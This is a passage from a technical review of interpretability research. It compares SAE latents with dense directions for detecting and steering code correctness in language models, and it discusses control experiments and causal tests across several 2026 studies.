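Activations can also be useful without steering. *On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) contrasts four models' activations on correct and incorrect programs for the same task to find a direction that can rank candidate programs. Given one working and one faulty program from a model, a probe with a within-problem AUROC of 0.677 ranks the working one higher 67.7% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Coder, ranking by the program's log probability would be slightly more accurate.

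A probe reading taken before the model starts writing can't rank attempts at the same problem, but it can help decide which problems to send to a stronger model. Di Cicco's probe of Qwen3-4B could be used this way. But it compared different problems, so steering along its direction might only make every prompt resemble an easier one.

Di Cicco also wanted to find a direction that distinguishes successful repairs, which would be much closer to what correcting a faulty program requires. After a failure, the model received its own code and the error output and tried again, up to four times. It solved only 20 of the 266 problems it had initially failed, 14 of them on the first retry. Fourteen examples are far too few to estimate a direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions, so the experiment could not show whether such a direction exists.

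### Latents and dense directions on the same tasks

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of the two methods, and it covers ordinary topics. It tested both on 500 concepts in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers in each model. The dense methods learned each concept from 144 example texts. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction, and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

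| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen on the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of means beat the latents at both detection and steering, though all of them steered far worse than a prompt. Choosing latents by how well they separated labelled examples (last row) raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. This result bears most directly on the Gemma experiments, because Tahimic and Cheng chose their steering latents in much the same way. Methods other than SAEs can also detect well but steer poorly. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well.

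Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs because the automatically written labels were poor. They labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B by matching them to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a steering strength separately for each. On several sites, steering with these latents then worked almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. They still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

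The reply mainly shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well. AxBench starts from a concept and measures how well a method can produce it, while the reply starts from the latents and keeps the concepts that they fit best. For code correctness, the concept is already chosen, so AxBench is the closer comparison. Prompting also worked better with the new tags, probably because they were simpler. The difference of means might have improved with them too, but the reply compares its latents with the older difference-of-means score.

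Tuning each latent's strength separately probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one value for all latents, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept.

A topic such as baseball is also easier to steer than correctness, because the same change suits nearly every sentence of the answer. CorrSteer, the method of Cho and colleagues, was tested on tasks closer to code, and it helped with single-letter answers but not with multi-step mathematics. Steering with dense directions also had clear effects on short answers, in *The Confidence Manifold*, but conflicting effects on programs. The length and variety of the output may therefore matter more than whether the direction comes from an SAE.

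A direct comparison on Gemma 2 2B would take little compute. An experimenter could compute the difference of means at layer 16 from the same problems that Tahimic and Cheng used to select latent 11225, then steer the 388 test problems with each direction, setting the strengths so that both change the text of the same number of programs. If the difference of means repaired many more programs than the latent, a single latent would capture too little of the signal. If neither did better than a direction computed from shuffled labels, replacing the SAE would not solve the problem.

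## Tests that separate a cause from a correlate

Researchers who call a latent causal may be claiming influence, reliance or specificity. Influence means that changing the latent changes the output. Reliance means that the model uses the latent when it encounters an error without any intervention. Specificity means that the latent affects correctness rather than, say, formatting or general text quality. Steering experiments mostly establish influence, but readers can easily mistake their results for evidence of reliance or specificity.

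Influence can occur without the others. Suppose a model prints a traceback whenever the score

$$S = 4n + \max(e-2,\,0) - 3$$

is above zero. Here $n$ is the activation of a latent for undefined names, and $e$ is the activation of the latent under study. Both are 2 on faulty code and 0 on sound code, so $S$ is 5 on faulty code and −3 on sound code. Clamping $e$ to 6, three times its maximum, raises the score on sound code to 1, and the model prints a traceback. But setting $e$ to zero on faulty code leaves $S$ at 5, because later layers ignore this latent until it exceeds 2. If the same clamp also made the model predict a cancelled train in a story about a journey, the effect would not be specific to code either. (A negative clamp would do nothing here, so the example does not reproduce everything that happened in Claude 3 Sonnet.)

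Something similar occurs in trained networks. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a tiny network to store 32 input features in 8 dimensions. The network sometimes gave two features exactly opposite directions, $\mathbf{d}$ and $-\mathbf{d}$. An SAE latent with direction $\mathbf{d}$ is active when the first feature is present but stays at zero when the second is, because ReLU removes negative values. Ablating the latent therefore has no effect on the second feature's output, but subtracting $\mathbf{d}$ raises that output very selectively. Bal found five such pairs.

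In these pairs the network depends on $-\mathbf{d}$, and only the latent is idle. Projection would have revealed the dependence, because it doesn't use the latent's activation. The same could happen with code. If a latent marks correct code and the opposite direction carries the error signal, zero ablation will show no effect on any buggy program. It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Bal's check on GPT-2 small matched only seven latents to known concepts, and one of them was inert.

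### A test for each claim

To show that a direction influences the output, an experimenter has to rule out that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, which requires testing several control directions at the same layer. The way size is measured can change the comparison, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They built two vectors from the same group of latents, each meant to make Llama 3.1 8B switch between "is" and "are". One used the activations computed by the SAE's encoder, and the other used refitted activations that reconstruct the residual stream at least as well. The encoder's vector made the switch on 175 of 304 inputs. Scaled to the same length, the refitted vector failed on 11 of those inputs and succeeded on one other. When they instead scaled it to change the model's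 next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the two vectors agreed on all 304 inputs.

Neither method of matching is always better. On 24 sentences about gender in Gemma 2 2B, matching the vector's length separately at each token gave closer agreement than matching the KL divergence. For code, it would be sensible to run the controls both ways. When the outcome is correctness, matching the KL divergence also equalizes part of the effect being measured. Zhang and colleagues tried leaving the two answer words out of the calculation, but a program has no such short list of answers. An experimenter could instead match the KL divergence on unrelated text and then run the controls on the programming problems.

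Varying the steering strength also tests a latent's influence. If the latent works as its label suggests, a stronger push should generally have a stronger effect until the model breaks down, and a negative push should have the opposite effect. Tahimic and Cheng already had much of the data needed to plot effect against strength. They tried coefficients at intervals of 10, then narrowed the range with a golden-section search, which assumes a single peak, but they report results only for the values they selected. The full curve would show whether their coefficient of 29 lies on a broad plateau or on a spike caused by one or two programs that happened to pass. They also report no results for negative coefficients. If the correct-steering direction represents correctness, a coefficient of −29 should break working programs in plausible ways.

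The search for the incorrect-steering coefficient shows the risk of relying on one summary score. Tahimic and Cheng averaged the corruption rate with the token similarity between the steered and original programs. This should have favoured subtle faults, but the search selected a coefficient of 287, at which the model produced repeated eights. They also report that even the control latent had a substantial impact at that coefficient.

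Researchers can test whether a model relies on a latent by removing it on ordinary inputs, with controls of the same kind, and checking whether the behaviour persists. Rewording the prompt is a useful second check. A misspelled variable is still an error if the function is called `plus` instead of `add`, or if the code is in a file instead of an interactive session. Reordering an MBPP problem's tests or paraphrasing its description doesn't change its solution either. If a latent's effect disappears or reverses under such changes, the model is probably not using it as a general signal of faulty code.

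Testing whether an intervention is specific to code correctness requires measuring unrelated abilities, such as copying text, continuing a story or doing arithmetic, at the same strength that produced the main effect. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* expects that ablating the code error latent would damage other abilities if the latent's label fits only its strongest activations.

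### An audit of multiple-choice answers

In October 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran most of these tests on latents that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and eight sets of questions. Each question appeared in three prompt templates and with its answers in several orders, so they could discard latents that mainly tracked the template, the order, the correct answer's letter or the topic. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this screen and a few other filters. They kept the 300 with the best evidence, then selected the 55 whose directions were most closely aligned with the choice between right and wrong answers.

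They tested each latent on up to ten questions on which it was most active. They set it to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they applied the same edits to randomly chosen latents that were also active on the test questions. The main measure was the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the strongest wrong one. These are the combined results for edits to the question and to the answer options:

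| | Selected latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35 (0.189%) | 8 (0.058%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 36 (0.158%) | 13 (0.089%) |

The selected latents had more influence. The difference in margin change was 0.041 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067), and the difference in the rate of corrections was 0.132 percentage points (0.024 to 0.257). But corrections were very rare, and the 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of latent and question, because five edits of one latent on one prompt can each count as a correction.

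Few answers changed because the shifts were small. If two answers are equally likely, a change of 0.187 in the margin raises one of them from 50% to about 54.7%. But the smaller model gave at least 70% probability to a wrong letter on 52.0% of prompts, which is more than nine tenths of its errors, and the proportion was similar for the larger model. To correct such an answer, the margin has to move by at least $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, over four times the average shift.

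The near-equal numbers of corrected and spoiled answers are limited evidence about whether a latent drives wrong answers, because the table combines edits that set the latent to zero with edits that raise it. If the latent is a cause, the first kind should correct some answers and the second should spoil others. A better test is whether an edit moves the margin in the same direction when only the wording changes, since a causal signal for "this answer is wrong" should not change sign when the options go from "A." to "(A)". Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the direction was unstable across prompt templates and answer orders, and that the selected latents were not clearly more consistent than random ones.

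The average change in margin grew with the strength of the edit, from 0.164 at one standard deviation to 0.268 at four, but the change grew at every step for only 51.8% of the combinations of latent and prompt, compared with 46.6% for random latents. At the last token of the prompt, the selected latents moved the margin less than random ones did (0.154 against 0.237). After an adjustment for the size of the edits and other differences, the selected latents' combined advantage over random ones fell to 0.021, with an interval that includes zero, although the advantage remained clear for edits to the answer options.

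Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding latents linked to false statements. At the last token, its latents moved the margin by 1.76 on average, about seven times as much as random latents. But they corrected 0.33% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.35% for the random latents. Of the latents that HalluSAE's classifier used, 95.5% failed the screen for templates, letters and similar shortcuts. HalluSAE's latents evidently influence which letter the model chooses strongly, but there is no sign that they favour the correct one.

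The screening would be useful for code, where an experimenter could check each candidate against prompt length, the numbers in the tests, the function's name and the type of problem. A screen for numbers might well have excluded the Gemma latent that promotes eights. The rarity of changed answers probably isn't a problem here, because steering with Gemma's correct-steering latent changed the test result on 28 of 388 problems (7%). Tahimic and Cheng had tuned their coefficient to change outcomes, and a program has many tokens at which a small effect can change the result. This makes a program easier to change than a single-letter answer, but it doesn't make the changes more likely to fix errors.

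### Detection without control

The latents in this audit were imperfect predictors, but Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, give a reason to doubt that better predictors would steer better. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented places and people, such as the capital of Norlandia, and it made up answers to about 70% of the questions. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly. One SAE latent in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, a separation score of 0.88, compared with 0.221 for the latent that Tahimic and Cheng used to steer towards correct code. Amplifying the layer 22 latent by up to 50 times produced no additional refusals, and the model gave two fewer correct answers about real names. Adding the difference of means, which also separated the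 names perfectly, made the model fabricate more.

Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, raised refusals to almost 100% on the same model with a latent for unknown names. The layer may explain the difference. They found the signal strongest around layer 9, which leaves many later layers to process a change, whereas layer 22 is near the end of a 26-layer model. They also added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, and multiplying a modest activation by 50 may add a smaller vector. The failure is therefore good evidence about the one latent tested, but weaker evidence about latents for unknown names in general.

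Galeone and colleagues explain their result by geometry. They measured a cosine of only 0.12 between a direction that detects invented names and one that produces refusals, and values between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They built both directions from the output weights of hand-picked words, and the small positive value may come from the word lists. The detection direction promotes "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" over "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The refusal direction promotes "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" over "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The lists agree on "I" and "The" and disagree on "It". If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give

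$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11.$$

The similar values across models may therefore be little evidence of how the models work. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. The failed steering result does not depend on this calculation.

They also report a success with thorough controls. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the rows of backticks that mark off code in a chat. Adding a direction built from the output weights for an opening brace and for a fence removed the fences every time, even though the added vector's norm was only 0.6% of the activation's. None of 100 random directions of the same length removed the fences, and neither did any of 10 directions built from irrelevant word pairs.

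A latent that perfectly predicted which programs fail might still be useless for repairing them, especially since programs need different corrections, whereas the same refusal works for every invented name. The success with fences shows that even very weak steering could raise a pass rate by changing only the formatting around the code.

### An effect that beat its controls

Random controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance would produce the same effect, but they don't show what the effect is. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) repeated Ferrando and colleagues' search on Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with that latent alone did not improve the model's judgement of when to refuse.

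Ablating 200 top-ranked latents together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations away from that of ablating 200 random ones. Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were true. For known names, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, the share of correct answers fell from 8% to zero, and the share that were neither fell from 30% to 23%. If most of the answers in that last group were refusals, a score that counted only needless refusals would have improved even though the model was making up more answers.

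When a model writes programs, unit tests give some protection against this mistake because they check whether the programs work. The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet have less protection because they measure whether an error message appears. A latent could produce tracebacks more often than 100 random directions without affecting whether the model judges code correctly. Even with unit tests, a latent that outperforms its controls may do so by changing the length or format of programs, so someone still has to read the outputs.

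### What a discovery score can predict

Most searches for latents start from a correlation between activations and behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, such a correlation does not determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream are always equal on ordinary prompts, so every observed vector is $(x,x)$, and the output is $x$. The model may compute the output from the first coordinate or the second. If it uses the second, adding 1 to only the first does not change the output, even though the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly on ordinary prompts. More ordinary prompts cannot distinguish the two cases, because the coordinates never differ.

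Steering routinely moves activations in directions that ordinary prompts do not produce. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the range of variation they had observed, partly because they compared groups of at most eleven prompts. Tahimic and Cheng had a milder version of this limitation, since they selected latents using about 487 coding problems and the residual stream had 2,304 dimensions.

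Researchers can get the missing information through attribution, which uses the model's gradient. Guo and colleagues tested it on four models, including Gemma 2 2B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two numbers. When ablating a single latent had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because predictions of no effect counted as wrong. In three of the models, it predicted little or no effect for about a third of the selected latent-task pairs, even though ablation should have had an effect. Nearly all of those latents were inactive at the last token, the only position the probe read.

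Tahimic and Cheng also read only the last token of the prompt, so their search could not find a latent that is active only on earlier tokens, such as a function's name or a number in the tests, however much it affects the program. Ranking latents by attribution over the whole prompt would remove this limitation, but it is difficult to choose an output to differentiate. Passing a test has no gradient, and the probability of one reference solution is a poor substitute when many programs would pass. The difference in log probability between a reference solution and a copy with one faulty operator would be more suitable, though it would only find latents that matter for that kind of fault.

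Attribution is also a local estimate, so it becomes less accurate as the steering gets larger. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a latent's maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the right direction in nearly all cases. At five times that amount, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. Templeton and colleagues clamped the code error latent to −5 times its maximum, so an attribution on the unaltered prompt might be a poor guide to the clamp's effect. The clamp is likewise a poor guide to what the latent contributes at its ordinary activation. Guo and colleagues do not claim that a latent with a high attribution is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

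Choosing latents by what they respond to can still identify ones that affect behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes experiments that made three kinds of edit to road scenes, including turning a green light red and adding a pedestrian, and recorded which latents responded. Each edit changed only one thing, which isolates a cause better than comparing unrelated scenes does. Latents that became more active after an edit also tended to make the planner brake harder when amplified. The equivalent for code would be to change `right` to `rihgt`, or `<` to `<=`, and steer with the latents that respond. Braking is an easier case, however, because it is a single quantity and braking harder is the right response to all three edits.

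### How the studies of code errors measure up

The table below reports these tests for the four latents that researchers have linked to code errors and then changed or removed. The latent from He et al. comes from a transcoder, not an SAE. "Not run" includes tests that the published main text does not report. The table omits the correctness direction in DiffuCoder that Miglani et al. compared with ten random ones, because it is a dense direction.

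Two of the passes have caveats. Gemma may need the correct-steering direction to write any code, whether correct or not. The result from He and colleagues consists of one repaired program, and both of its passes come from the same experiment.

| Test | Code error latent (Templeton and colleagues) | Correct-steering latent (Tahimic and Cheng) | Incorrect-steering latent (Tahimic and Cheng) | "Greedy matching" latent (He and colleagues) |
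|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the output | Passed, with one output per prompt | Passed, 28 of 388 test results changed | Passed, but the output was repeated eights | Passed, in one program |
| Several controls of equal size at the same layer | Not run | Not run (one control, from layer 1) | Not run (one control, from layer 1) | Not run |
| Graded strengths | Not run | Several tried, only the best reported | Several tried, only the best reported | Not run |
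| Both signs | Passed in part, with opposite effects on different prompts | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Removal on ordinary inputs | Not run | Passed, 97 of 116 working programs broke (control: 22) | Failed, 6 of 272 failing programs repaired (control: 15) | Passed, in one program |
| Reworded prompts | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Unrelated abilities | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
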